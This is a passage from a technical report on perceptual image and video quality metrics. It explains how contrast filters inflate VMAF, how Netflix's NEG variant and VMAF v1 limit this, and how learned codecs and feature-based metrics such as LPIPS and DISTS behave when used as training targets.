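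S is the local variance of the original, σ_V² is the variance of the noise that processing added, and σ_N² is the variance of the modelled noise in the viewer's eye. An exact copy has g = 1 and σ_V² = 0, so its VIF is 1. Compression and downscaling weaken detail, so g is below 1. Added contrast raises g above 1, which raises VIF above 1 unless the processing also adds enough noise to offset the increase.

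DLM rewards contrast because of an exception in its rules. It first splits the original and decoded pictures into detail of different sizes and directions. Suppose that at some point the original has vertical detail of strength 20 and the decoded picture has 12. DLM counts 12 as surviving. If the decoded picture has 30, DLM counts only 20 as surviving and treats the other 10 as an added impairment, which VMAF ignores. Without the exception, the total surviving detail can't exceed the original's.

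However, DLM's designers wanted to recognise deliberate contrast enhancement, which strengthens vertical and horizontal detail by the same factor. When the ratio between the two stays almost constant, DLM counts everything in the decoded picture as surviving detail. If the original has 20 and 10, a decoded picture with 30 and 15 gets credit for all of it. One with 30 and 10 gets credit for only 20 and 10, because the ratio has changed. Li describes sharpening and histogram equalisation as local versions of the same contrast increase. (Histogram equalisation spreads a picture's brightness values over more of the available range.)

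Li tested sharpening and histogram equalisation on the first frame of a standard clip called Akiyo, without compressing it, and switched off the final step that limits VMAF to between 0 and 100. The untouched frame scored 97.4 against itself. It scored 112.0 after sharpening and 144.0 after histogram equalisation. Sharpening lowered the frame's VIF at all four scales, to 0.76 for the finest detail, but raised its DLM to 1.07, which alone was enough to lift the total by almost 15 points.

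The regression probably exaggerates these small excesses. Netflix fitted it to videos whose compression and scaling damage normally keeps VIF and DLM at or below 1. The ratings don't show how much better a picture looks when DLM is 1.07, so a score of 144 is an extrapolation well beyond "excellent". Sharpening alone is enough to take a video outside the range Netflix fitted, which is the extremal Goodhart effect from section 1.

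Section 4 gave a reason to want a metric on which only the original gets the best score. With VMAF, an altered frame may score higher than the original. The usual limit of 100 hides this, because the sharpened and equalised frames both appear as 100.

### From six extra points to a tripled score

*Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues, 2019) was one of the early demonstrations. It came from a group at Moscow State University that compares video codecs every year. Readers had been asking the group to use VMAF, but its members worried that developers could tune their codecs to win, so the group looked for filters that raise VMAF while hardly changing SSIM.

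The researchers tried histogram equalisation and unsharp masking, which sharpens a picture by subtracting a blurred copy from it and adding some of the difference back. A search program chose the settings for each of four high-definition videos. The researchers then compressed the filtered videos with x264, a widely used encoder, at 3 megabits per second, and scored them against the unfiltered originals.

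Some settings of histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74 on a time-lapse video of a bay, filmed in flat colours, while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. By Netflix's rule of thumb, a six-point rise should be a visible improvement. Unsharp masking also raised VMAF considerably on two other videos, but on the fourth, a running crowd, it didn't raise the score and equalisation raised it only a little.

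SSIM is a weak check on this kind of filter because it penalises moderate contrast changes lightly (section 3). In one of Li's examples, a frame with a uniform contrast increase had an SSIM of 0.987 but a PSNR of only 24.4 dB. Zvezdakova's group also left viewer tests for later work, so although its results show that VMAF can rise without any improvement in compression, they don't show whether the pictures got worse.

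In 2020 Google gave libaom, an AV1 encoder, a VMAF mode that sharpens frames before compressing them. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) reports figures that Deng, Han and Xu measured in 2020. With this preprocessing, the encoder needed 37.91 per cent less bitrate to reach the same VMAF score, compared with 4.69 per cent less when it only changed its coding decisions to favour VMAF.

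A stream that would have used 1,000 kilobits per second therefore needs about 621 with preprocessing and 953 without it. Sharpening raises the VMAF score, so the encoder can compress the picture harder until the score falls back to where it was. Most of the saving with preprocessing comes from giving the encoder a different picture to code, while the saving without it comes from choosing among ways to code the same source, which section 1 described as a more limited kind of optimisation. Neither figure shows whether viewers would find the smaller file equally good.

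Siniukov's group, also at Moscow State University, searched much more widely and then asked viewers to judge the results. It collected 618 high-definition videos, including professional footage, users' own recordings and computer graphics. For each type of filter, a search program tuned the settings on the first ten frames of each video to maximise VMAF. The most effective filter was CLAHE, a form of histogram equalisation that works on small areas and limits how far contrast can rise. The median gain was 50.2 per cent and the largest was 218.8 per cent. The gains remained after compression at 2 to 10 megabits per second and were generally larger at the higher bitrates. The group found that the picture usually looked worse when VMAF rose by more than 50 points.

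In the viewer test, 114 people recruited online compared pairs of versions of six videos and gave 1,584 answers. One version was the original, and the other five had gone through filters that raised VMAF by an average of 46 per cent. Viewers still preferred the original in 58.3 per cent of its comparisons. Siniukov and colleagues take this to mean that people mostly couldn't tell the filtered videos from the original. That doesn't quite follow, because the original could also average near half by clearly beating some versions and losing to others.

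The ranking suggests that something like this happened. Viewers most liked the videos treated with Drago's tone mapping, which redistributes brightness so that dark and bright areas both show detail. They preferred these even to the originals. They least liked the videos treated with both unsharp masking and gamma correction, which lightens or darkens the middle brightness levels. Yet the average VMAF gains were nearly the same, at 37 for tone mapping and 35 for the combination.

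| Treatment | Average gain in VMAF | Viewers' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CLAHE | 68 | Between best and worst |
| Drago's tone mapping | 37 | Best of the six versions |
| Gamma correction and unsharp masking | 35 | Worst of the six versions |
| Unsharp masking alone | 34 | Between best and worst |

So the increase in VMAF was a very poor indicator of whether a filter had helped. With only six videos, the exact order of the filters is uncertain, but the test is much better evidence than SSIM that VMAF can rise a lot without any improvement in true quality.

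### What NEG limits

In July 2020, Li's memo introduced Netflix's answer, a variant called VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It keeps the same six numbers and regression, but limits the credit for added contrast in two places. In VIF, any gain g above 1 counts as 1. In DLM, the surviving detail can't exceed the detail in the original, even when the exception for contrast enhancement applies. Li also made both limits adjustable, so users can allow some of the gain.

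The effect on the Akiyo frame is large. The last two rows of this table show the frame after libaom compressed it at the same quality setting, with and without the VMAF mode.

| Akiyo frame | VMAF, without the limit of 100 | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| libaom, normal mode | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| libaom, VMAF mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

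Under NEG, the VMAF mode drops from almost 10 points ahead to almost 6 behind, which shows that its apparent advantage came from enhancement. We can't tell from this comparison which mode compresses better, because it covers only one frame and holds the encoder's quality setting constant rather than the file size.

Li also checked whether the limits made VMAF less accurate on ordinary encodes. The correlations with viewers' ratings hardly changed on two sets of videos, one with compression damage and the other with both compression and scaling damage. NEG scores were typically 1 to 3 points lower than standard VMAF scores.

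The two versions of VMAF perform equally well on the validation sets, because compression and scaling rarely push VIF or DLM above 1. This was good news for Netflix, but, as with the two-bit codec in section 1, validation did not reveal how much the metrics differ. Their scores for the equalised frame are 65 points apart.

### Why Netflix kept both versions

Netflix could not simply replace VMAF with NEG, because sharpening can improve a picture and people don't always prefer the version closest to the source. The Broadcast Knowledge, a site about broadcasting technology, gives the example of a video of an overcast day that one encoder makes a little brighter and bluer. Viewers might prefer that version even though it is less faithful to the original. The popularity of tone mapping in Siniukov's test is evidence that viewers sometimes do prefer an altered picture. Siniukov and colleagues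 also cite an earlier experiment in which blurring a video lowered its PSNR but viewers thought it looked better.

Li makes the same case for VMAF. Developers of games, virtual reality and services for users' own videos often enhance the picture deliberately, and a metric that predicts viewers' opinions should register a successful enhancement. Part of the gain in score can therefore reflect a real improvement. But Li concedes that VMAF overestimates the quality of over-enhanced pictures, because it has no point at which more contrast starts to lower the score.

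Whether that real part should count depends on what the test is for. A streaming service that wants to know how its finished video looks has a reason to include enhancement. Someone comparing two codecs doesn't, because the same sharpening filter would work in front of either one. Developers of closed-source encoders can also hide the filter inside the encoder, where outsiders can't switch it off.

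Netflix therefore recommended NEG for comparing codecs and ordinary VMAF for judging compression and enhancement together. In Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model*, video consultant Jan Ozer similarly suggested ordinary VMAF for day-to-day encoder settings and NEG for comparing codecs or preprocessing methods. He added that such comparisons should also include tests with viewers. Developers of preprocessing software can report both scores, as *Deep Perceptual Preprocessing* (2021) does for a neural network that alters each frame before an ordinary codec compresses it.

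Ordinary VMAF is safe for choosing encoder settings only if they don't include the amount of sharpening, because the highest scores tend to go to pictures that have been sharpened too much.

### Raising NEG

NEG is harder to inflate than VMAF, but it can still be inflated. Siniukov's group repeated the search with NEG in place of VMAF, this time on 22 videos and with compression included. Gamma correction combined with unsharp masking raised NEG the most, by 5.93 per cent on average and 23.6 per cent at most, and the gain exceeded 5 per cent on 15 of the videos. Viewers had liked this combination least in the earlier test, although the group didn't ask viewers to rate the versions tuned for NEG.

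Siniukov and colleagues don't explain why NEG still rises, but the formulas suggest one likely reason. The limits remove credit only for detail stronger than the original's. Compression usually weakens detail, and sharpening beforehand can offset the loss. Take an area where the original signal is 15 times as strong as the assumed noise in the eye, as in section 4's example, and ignore any noise that compression adds.

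| Strength of detail after compression (g) | VIF in ordinary VMAF | VIF in NEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.00 |

A codec that weakens detail by a fifth scores 0.85. Sharpening the source enough to cancel that loss raises the score to 1 under both versions. Some of this may be a legitimate improvement, since the decoded detail is closer in strength to the original. But the last two rows show that NEG's version of VIF doesn't penalise overshooting. If only part of the picture needs sharpening, a filter that sharpens everything raises VIF in that part and lowers it very little elsewhere.

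DLM has to provide most of the penalty for excess contrast. In Li's frame with a uniform contrast increase, VIF under NEG stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, DLM fell to 0.96, and the total score was 88.0. Gamma correction also changes average brightness, but that change adds no penalty of its own because none of the six numbers measures it.

Siniukov's group concluded that neither version of VMAF should be the only quality measure in a codec comparison without viewer tests. LPIPS and DISTS share this weakness, since preprocessing can raise them too. The filters in the Moscow experiments had only a few adjustable settings, but a neural codec trained on NEG, the subject of section 6, can change the picture in far more ways.

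### VMAF v1

In June 2026 Netflix released VMAF v1, a new generation of models that applies the NEG limits by default. The older models, including the original NEG, are now called v0. According to a short summary, thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, the new default is meant to preserve creative intent. That puts more emphasis on what the film-makers made and less on what viewers might like, so a more colourful sky counts as an error even if most people prefer it.

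The other changes make the score cover more kinds of damage. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *VMAF v1*, Netflix's own announcement, that selecting resolutions by v0 score tended to give too high a resolution at low bitrates. v0 gave a higher score to a sharp picture with compression damage than to a softer one without it, although the damage could annoy viewers more than the softness. They blame this partly on DLM, which penalises lost detail but is less sensitive to distractions such as visible blocks.

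To remedy this, they brought back a measurement that VMAF's designers had originally left out. The research that introduced DLM also included a score for added impairments, called AIM. AIM uses the part of the decoded picture that DLM sets aside, such as the extra 10 in the earlier example with 20 and 30. Version 1 adds AIM to DLM in a weighted sum, so false detail now lowers the score directly.

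Banding needed its own term. It appears when a codec turns a smooth gradient, such as a clear sky, into a few flat steps with visible edges between them. Suppose the brightness of a sky rises smoothly from 100 to 108 and the codec replaces it with two flat bands at 102 and 106. No pixel is off by more than 2, and the PSNR is about 47 dB, which normally indicates excellent quality, but a viewer may see a line across the sky. *BANDING VS. QUALITY* (2022) says metrics have trouble with banding because small changes in pixel values can strongly affect perceived quality.

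VMAF v0 had particular trouble with banding. A smooth sky has almost no detail to lose, so DLM hardly changes, and VIF gives such areas little weight. The false edge is an added impairment, which v0 ignored. Netflix already had a separate banding detector called CAMBI, and *BANDING VS. QUALITY* proposed a simple way to combine it with VMAF. Version 1 uses CAMBI as an input to the regression.

Fora Soft describes the remaining changes in version 1. A modified form of the quality metric SpEED-QA measures damage in the colour channels, so colour bleeding lowers the score. DLM takes viewing distance into account, because the same flaw is harder to see from further away. Netflix also removed VIF, the slowest component to compute. Removing it eliminates one of the two ways contrast could raise VMAF, and the NEG limit still restricts the other. Version 1 is faster than v0 and matches or beats its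 accuracy on most of Netflix's test sets.

Adding terms is the right way to fix blind spots, as section 1 explained, but each new term addresses a fault that people had already noticed, and an optimiser may find others. A uniform shift in brightness probably still lowers the score very little, since DLM and AIM both measure detail rather than average brightness. The new terms can also have the wrong weights. The ratings used to fit the regression determine how much a band in the sky counts relative to blur elsewhere, and accuracy on existing test sets is a poor guide to how v1 will behave when an encoder optimises for it. The percentages from Moscow apply only to v0, because the changes in v1 affect the components that those filters exploited.

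Adoption will also take time. In November 2026, Fora Soft noted that FFmpeg, which many engineers use to run VMAF, still used the 2016-style v0 model unless the user chose another. That default lacks the banding and colour terms and the NEG limits, so sharpening can still raise its score.

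## Learned codecs fine-tuned on VMAF NEG

Fine-tuning a learned codec on VMAF NEG means continuing its training with NEG in the loss, which can adjust all of the codec's millions of parameters to raise the score. The idea is attractive despite the weaknesses described in section 5, because NEG matched human ratings of one learned codec's pictures better than any other metric in the comparison.

### How well NEG matched the ratings

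Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, tested JPEG AI, the neural standard from section 3. They compressed five photographs at ten file sizes each, from 0.3 to 1.65 bits per pixel. In an online test, 459 people gave 96,200 answers about which of two versions was more distorted. Most trials magnified the pictures, doubled every difference from the original and flickered between the two, so that viewers could detect very small flaws.

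The group combined these 50 pictures with 250 from five conventional codecs and compared 15 metrics with the ratings. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation for some of the metrics.

| Metric | All 300 pictures | The 50 JPEG AI pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CVVDP | 0.961 | 0.843 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.941 | 0.918 |
| HDR-VDP-3 (a model of human vision) | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| VMAF NEG | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| VMAF | 0.891 | 0.899 |
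| PSNR, brightness only | 0.816 | 0.815 |

NEG agreed best with viewers on the JPEG AI pictures, but it came sixth over all 300 pictures, where CVVDP was significantly better than every other metric. The group ran no significance test on the JPEG AI pictures alone, where NEG's lead over HDR-VDP-3 is small. Those 50 pictures also come from only five photographs. A smaller file nearly always looks worse, so most metrics should put the ten versions of one photograph in roughly the right order. The metrics differ mainly in how they compare one photograph with another, and five photographs are very few for testing that.

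The JPEG AI column arguably deserves more weight when the aim is to fine-tune a learned codec. Jenadeleh and colleagues found that most metrics overrated JPEG AI relative to the conventional codecs. If the excess were the same for every JPEG AI picture, it would lower a metric's overall correlation but would not harm training (see section 1). However, JPEG AI is trained with squared error and MS-SSIM, so the 0.963 describes pictures from a codec that was not optimised for NEG.

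### A network that imitates VMAF

Researchers wanted to train codecs on VMAF well before this, but Netflix's software returns a score without a gradient, and many researchers described VMAF as non-differentiable.

*ProxIQA* (Chen, Bampis and colleagues, 2019) uses a small neural network to predict the VMAF score from the original and decoded pictures. The network is differentiable, so a codec can train on its predictions instead of on VMAF itself. Training the network requires no human ratings, because VMAF can compute the target score for any pair of pictures.

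At first, the imitator was trained once and then frozen. The codec soon pushed the predicted score close to 100 while the true VMAF stayed much lower. For one Kodak photograph, the imitator predicted 97.74 and the true score was 5.35.

Chen's group explains this as a failure of interpolation. A network can estimate scores for pictures similar to its training examples, but its estimates may be badly wrong for others. The available training pictures had distortions such as JPEG damage, blur and noise, which look very different from a neural codec's artefacts. Training the codec also favours anything that raises the predicted score, so the codec tends to produce pictures that the imitator scores too highly. This is the extremal Goodhart effect again, with VMAF as the true goal and the imitator as the proxy.

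The remedy was to train the two networks in turn. At each step, the codec is first adjusted slightly to raise the predicted score while the imitator stays fixed. The program then computes the true VMAF of the codec's latest pictures and adjusts the imitator to match. If the codec produces a picture with a predicted score of 97 and a true score of 5, this adjustment corrects the imitator's error, so similar pictures no longer get a high predicted score. The imitator must be retrained continually because the codec produces new kinds of artefacts at different stages of training. With continual retraining, the predicted and true scores agreed closely from early on.

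Retraining makes the imitator's scores match VMAF's, but it doesn't correct VMAF's own errors in predicting what viewers prefer. Correcting those the same way would require viewers to rate new pictures throughout a training run of 2.1 million steps.

The new version needed about 20 per cent fewer bits on average, and up to 31 per cent fewer, than the same codec trained on squared error to reach the same VMAF score. *Perceptually Optimizing Deep Image Compression* (Chen, Bampis and colleagues, 2020), a shorter companion paper, reports an average saving of 28.7 per cent with a more modern codec.

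Chen and colleagues also tested the *ProxIQA* result by showing 41 volunteers pairs of compressed versions of ten Kodak photographs and asking which they preferred. For the same viewer rating, the VMAF-trained codec needed 17.7 per cent fewer bits on average, and between 9 and 32.3 per cent fewer on individual photographs. Viewer preferences therefore confirmed most of the saving, though some of it may have come from added contrast, which ordinary VMAF rewards and viewers often like.

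### What the pixel error contributed

The *ProxIQA* loss also included a term for pixel error, which Chen's group kept to stabilise training because the imitator, and therefore the loss, changed at every step. An experiment with SSIM suggests that the term did more than stabilise training. SSIM is differentiable, so the group trained codecs on it directly, with and without the pixel-error term. The table shows how many more or fewer bits each codec needed than one trained on squared error to reach the same score.

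| Training target | Same SSIM | Same MS-SSIM | Same VMAF | Same PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM alone | −29% | −12% | +40% | +134% |
| SSIM and pixel error | −22% | −20% | +12% | +15% |

Adding the pixel error reduced the saving measured by SSIM by about a quarter, but the codec did better on each of the other three metrics. The version trained on SSIM alone preserved fine detail well but got colours wrong. It evidently achieved part of its higher SSIM score by doing worse on qualities that SSIM barely measures.

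The codec trained on imitated VMAF also stayed fairly close to the original pixels. On the Kodak pictures it needed only about 5 per cent more bits than the squared-error version for the same PSNR. Its success with viewers is therefore evidence for VMAF combined with pixel error, but little evidence about VMAF alone.

### Computing the gradient directly

The imitator was unnecessary, because VMAF itself can be written in a form that provides gradients. Aistov and Koroteev (2023), in *VMAF Re-implementation on PyTorch*, rewrote VMAF and NEG in a programming framework that calculates gradients automatically, and their scores differed from those of Netflix's software by about 0.01 points. VMAF consists of ordinary operations such as filters, logarithms and exponentials, plus some clipping, which cuts values off at a limit. Clipping leaves a few points without a derivative, but so does mean absolute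 error, which is a common training loss.

They tested the new version on ordinary VMAF by training a single 7 × 7 sharpening filter. They made its weights add up to 1 to keep average brightness unchanged. They also had to remove VMAF's upper limit of 100, because an unprocessed picture already scores close to 100 and a score stuck at the limit has no gradient. At equal PSNR, the trained filter reached a higher VMAF score than ordinary unsharp masking.

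With the limit removed, the score kept climbing, and Aistov and Koroteev had to stop the training early. They describe the score as growing to infinity and attribute this to the regression that combines VMAF's components. That regression can't produce an infinite score, because it adds up a fixed number of weighted terms, each of which is at most its weight. But nothing keeps its maximum near 100, and training a filter with only 49 weights was enough to push the score outside the meaningful part of the scale.

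NEG should be a safer target because it limits how much added contrast can raise the score. Computing gradients directly from NEG also means that a codec can no longer gain by exploiting errors in an approximation of the metric, so any rise in the score is a true rise in NEG.

### A higher score and a ruined picture

In February 2026, researchers published a study of learned codecs trained on NEG in this way. They used three existing codecs, Mbt2018, Cheng2020 and TCM, from 2018, 2020 and 2023. They fine-tuned either the encoder or the decoder of each, left the other half unchanged, and tested the results on the 24 Kodak photographs.

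The clearest failure came from training the Cheng2020 decoder on NEG alone.

| Cheng2020 decoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VMAF NEG | 79.78 | 85.10 |
| PSNR | 31.55 dB | 13.86 dB |
| Typical error, on a scale of 255 | 7 | 52 |

The pictures had visible lines and ringing, although by Netflix's rule of thumb a gain of 5.3 points is almost enough for most viewers to notice an improvement. The squared error was 59 times as large as before, and PSNR was even lower than the 14.75 dB of the VIF-trained codec's test photograph in section 4.

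Training the encoder alone on NEG did far less damage. PSNR fell by about 2.3 dB, a 1.7-fold increase in squared error.

NEG's construction suggests how such a bad picture can score so well. A decoder doesn't have the original, so it can't determine exactly how much compression has weakened the detail in each area. Suppose the remaining strength is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0 of the original. Using the figures from section 5 and ignoring noise, leaving the detail alone gives a VIF of 0.85 or 1.00 under NEG, or 0.925 on average. Strengthening everything by a quarter gives 1.00 in both cases, because NEG treats any excess as an exact match. Overshooting therefore gives the best average score on this component when the loss of detail is uncertain. Squared error would penalise the excess as well as the shortfall. Too much strength around edges produces halos and ringing, which fits what the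 researchers saw.

Something besides overshooting probably contributed to the PSNR of 13.86 dB. A uniform brightness shift of 50 levels would alone lower PSNR to about 14 dB, and NEG, like VMAF, is insensitive to such shifts and to colour. Once no other loss term constrains brightness and colour, they can drift as a side effect of changes that raise the score.

VMAF v1, which Netflix released four months after this study, should detect the false detail and the colour damage, but probably not a uniform brightness shift.

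### Why the decoder has more room

When only the encoder changes, the pictures are still limited to those the original decoder can produce. A Kodak photograph at 0.33 bits per pixel takes about 130,000 bits, which allows an enormous number of possible files. But the decoder was trained to turn files into reasonable pictures. The encoder also has to keep the file small, and unusual files tend to take more bits.

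A decoder under training produces the pixels directly. The encoder is fixed, so the file size R is fixed too, and minimising R + λD means minimising D. The decoder can therefore add patterns that raise its score without using any more bits, whereas improving the metric in the two-bit codec of section 1 meant taking bits from something else.

The decoder's last layers control the pixels most directly. Earlier layers work on a smaller, more abstract version of the picture. The last layers enlarge it to full size and apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture. A slight change to those weights can therefore repeat a pattern everywhere, which is a plausible source of regular lines.

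According to Jenadeleh and colleagues, the JPEG AI standard fixes the decoder, including its network weights, but leaves the encoder open. A company can therefore take the safer option of fine-tuning only the encoder, using any metric it likes, and every standard decoder will still be able to open the files. A fine-tuned decoder would no longer conform to the standard.

### A loss with three parts

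The February study's remedy was to combine NEG with squared error and MS-SSIM. The best weighting of the three depended on whether the researchers were training the encoder or the decoder.

| Part trained | Squared error | VMAF NEG | MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Decoder | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three terms cover some of each other's weaknesses. Squared error registers brightness, colour and overshoot, all of which NEG misses or penalises too little. It also grows quickly as a picture departs from the original, so a trick that gains 5 points in NEG but multiplies squared error by 59 is heavily penalised. MS-SSIM is useful in textured areas. Mohammadi and colleagues describe earlier tests in which it reproduced contrast masking well, and better than VMAF did.

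The decoder needs much more squared error in its loss than the encoder does, which makes sense because it has much more freedom. Once the loss includes some squared error, though, the decoder's results depend less on the exact mixture than the encoder's do. For the losses other than NEG alone, the researchers measured the gap between the best and worst results, averaged over the three codecs.

| Gap between best and worst | Encoder trained | Decoder trained |
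|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 2.35 dB | 0.44 dB |
| MS-SSIM | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| VMAF NEG | 6.93 | 2.24 |

This is consistent with the earlier result because changing an encoder's target changes which details go into the file, while a decoder can only present the information it receives. Squared error pulls the decoder's output towards the average of the possible originals (section 2), and adding small amounts of the other metrics doesn't move it far from there, but without squared error the same decoder can produce almost anything.

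The team also paired each codec's best encoder with its best decoder. This mostly gave no improvement over the tuned encoder with the original decoder. They had trained the encoder and decoder separately, so the new decoder had never learned from the new encoder's files. Training the two together might work better.

The mixed losses ranked best overall, and the researchers describe their results as very balanced. But the ranking used PSNR, MS-SSIM and NEG, which the mixed loss also optimises, so it favours codecs trained on that loss. The MS-SSIM rankings in section 3 had the same kind of bias. The ranking does show that the mixed loss avoids improving one metric at the expense of another, and PSNR in particular would reveal another collapse like that of the Cheng2020 decoder. It can't show whether people prefer the tuned codec to the original.

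The researchers judged the decoded pictures themselves and included cropped samples, but ran no formal viewer test. The samples from the tuned encoders differ mostly in colour and small details, such as the saturation of some leaves, the colour of a rubber boat and the stains on it. The researchers thought the 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 mixture looked best and closest to the originals. With the tuned decoders, they found NEG alone visibly worst but had no clear favourite among the other losses.

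The evidence that the mixture prevents a collapse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves pictures. This study had no viewer test. *ProxIQA* did, but it used ordinary VMAF and an older codec. Tatwawadi and colleagues also asked viewers to judge their codec, which they trained on several losses at once (section 9), but a similar test of a codec fine-tuned on NEG would need to include the untuned version of the same codec at the same file size.

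## Metrics built on neural-network features, as judges and as targets

LPIPS and DISTS compare two pictures by their features, the numbers that a neural network calculates to recognise what a photograph shows. The network learned these features by naming objects, not by judging picture quality. Even so, viewers ranked the codec that Ding and colleagues trained on DISTS first of eleven, and the one they trained on LPIPS second (section 4).

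### How LPIPS compares features

An image classifier such as VGG processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces dozens or hundreds of feature maps, grids of numbers showing how strongly a pattern is present at each place. Early maps respond mostly to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and later ones to larger shapes. Researchers were already using VGG's features in training losses when Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested how well those features match human judgement.

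Their metric, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), uses five of VGG's layers. At each position in a layer, it collects the values of all the feature maps into a list and rescales the list so that its squares add up to 1. It then compares the lists for the two pictures:

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₚ − ŷₗₚ)‖².

Here x̂ₗₚ and ŷₗₚ are the rescaled lists at position p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions, and wₗ holds one weight per feature map. The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each difference by its own weight. LPIPS is therefore a weighted squared error between features instead of pixels.

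The rescaling discards the overall strength of the features at each position, so LPIPS measures only their mixture. With two maps, for example, the values 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do the values 6 and 8.

To fit the weights, Zhang's group showed people an original patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts and the output of 96 neural networks built to produce typical neural artefacts. The whole dataset holds 484,000 judgements. The group left VGG unchanged and fitted only the 1,472 weights, with a small extra network that predicted the choice from the two LPIPS distances.

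Fitting the weights to people's choices added at most about 1.5 percentage points of agreement on pictures from real image-processing programs. Before any fitting, the features of three classifiers already agreed with people's choices 67 to 69 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for squared error and for SSIM. People themselves reached only 74 per cent, because they often disagreed with one another. A network with random weights did little better than the older metrics, so the features have to come from training on some visual task.

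When Zhang's group used the human choices to adjust the whole classifier instead of only the 1,472 weights, the metric agreed with people more often on the kinds of distortion used for fitting but less often on the real programs' pictures. The extra freedom made the metric overfit its own dataset.

### One patch of grass for another

LPIPS compares features position by position, so it handles textures poorly. If a codec replaces a patch of grass with different grass of the same kind, every blade is in the wrong place, but a viewer hardly notices. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity*, the paper that introduced DISTS, compares a photograph of grass with a JPEG-compressed copy and a second patch of the same grass. People rated the second patch above the JPEG, while LPIPS and seven other metrics ranked the JPEG higher.

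DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) uses the same five VGG layers plus the picture's red, green and blue values, which makes 1,475 maps in all. For each map it calculates two terms borrowed from SSIM:

l = (2μ_xμ_y + c₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)

s = (2σ_xy + c₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂).

The constants are tiny. Unlike SSIM, DISTS takes the means, variances and covariance over the whole map, not over small windows. The texture term l asks only for the right average response, wherever the responses occur. The structure term s asks for the responses to be in the right places. The final distance is

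D = 1 − Σ (αl + βs),

where every map has its own positive α and β, and all the weights together add up to 1.

We can see how this changes the ranking by looking at four positions in a hypothetical feature map that responds to blades of grass.

| Picture | Responses | Average | Squared error | Texture term | Structure term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grass | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
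| Different grass | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Smoothed grass | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

Squared error between the features gives the smoothed grass a better score than the different grass. DISTS ranks them the other way round, because the different grass matches the original's average feature values and neither version has the blades in the right places. The original still scores best of the three, so DISTS does penalise the different grass, but less than the smoothed grass.

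This works only if averages describe a texture well enough. Ding's group tested this by adjusting random noise until all its averages matched those of a texture photograph. The results looked like new samples of the same texture.

The group fitted α and β to match human ratings and, at the same time, to give a small distance between two patches cut from the same texture. The ratings came from KADID-10k, a set of 81 photographs, each distorted in 25 ways at five strengths. The group kept the weights on the raw pixels at 0.02 or above so that only the original would get the perfect score.

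The group made 150 texture pictures and had ten people rank them. DISTS had a rank correlation of 0.910 with their rankings, compared with 0.392 for LPIPS and 0.307 for SSIM. On a texture set made by others, DISTS reached 0.923 and LPIPS 0.663.

Because the texture term averages over the whole picture, extra texture in one region can offset missing texture in another, and only the structure term registers the difference. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* adds that the area needed to capture a texture varies, since a fine, regular pattern repeats within a smaller window than a coarser one.

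### How checkerboards get through

VGG halves the width and height of its maps four times between the five layers that LPIPS uses. It does this by max pooling, which divides a map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. If one map has the value 8 everywhere and another alternates 8 and 0 in a checkerboard, every block in both maps contains an 8. Pooling therefore turns both into a uniform 8, and no later layer can distinguish them. LPIPS can still detect the checkerboard in layers before the pooling, but the later layers add nothing to the penalty.

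Max pooling also distorts the gradient. Only the largest value in each two-by-two block affects the later layers, so the other three receive no gradient. Other networks shrink their maps with strided convolution, in which a filter moves two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, the pixels along a row alternate between falling inside one window and two, and in two dimensions the number ranges from one to four. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) write in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that the network is then much more sensitive to some pixels than others "for no good reason".

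Unequal filter weights have a similar effect even when the windows don't overlap. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) applies a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a uniform picture, moving the filter two pixels at a time. The gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every block and −1 for the fourth, so it forms a regular pattern unrelated to the picture.

Training can transfer such a pattern to the output. Odena's group trained picture-generating networks against discriminators and found strong artefacts repeating every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer used strided convolution, but only very mild ones with an ordinary first layer. The layers that a generating network uses to enlarge its picture can also produce checkerboards, sometimes before any training, so a checkerboard alone doesn't prove that the metric caused it.

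DISTS reduces the problem with a form of pooling from *Geodesics of learned representations* (Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2015), which squares the values, blurs them, keeps every second one and takes the square root. The checkerboard of 8 and 0 becomes about 5.7, the root of the average of 64 and 0, while the uniform map stays at 8. Blurring is standard before shrinking a signal because the smaller grid can't represent the finest patterns and would otherwise turn them into false coarse ones.

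This pooling still loses information, since it would give the same result for a uniform map of 5.7 as for the checkerboard. DISTS can detect the difference because it also compares raw pixels, though it may give them too little weight.

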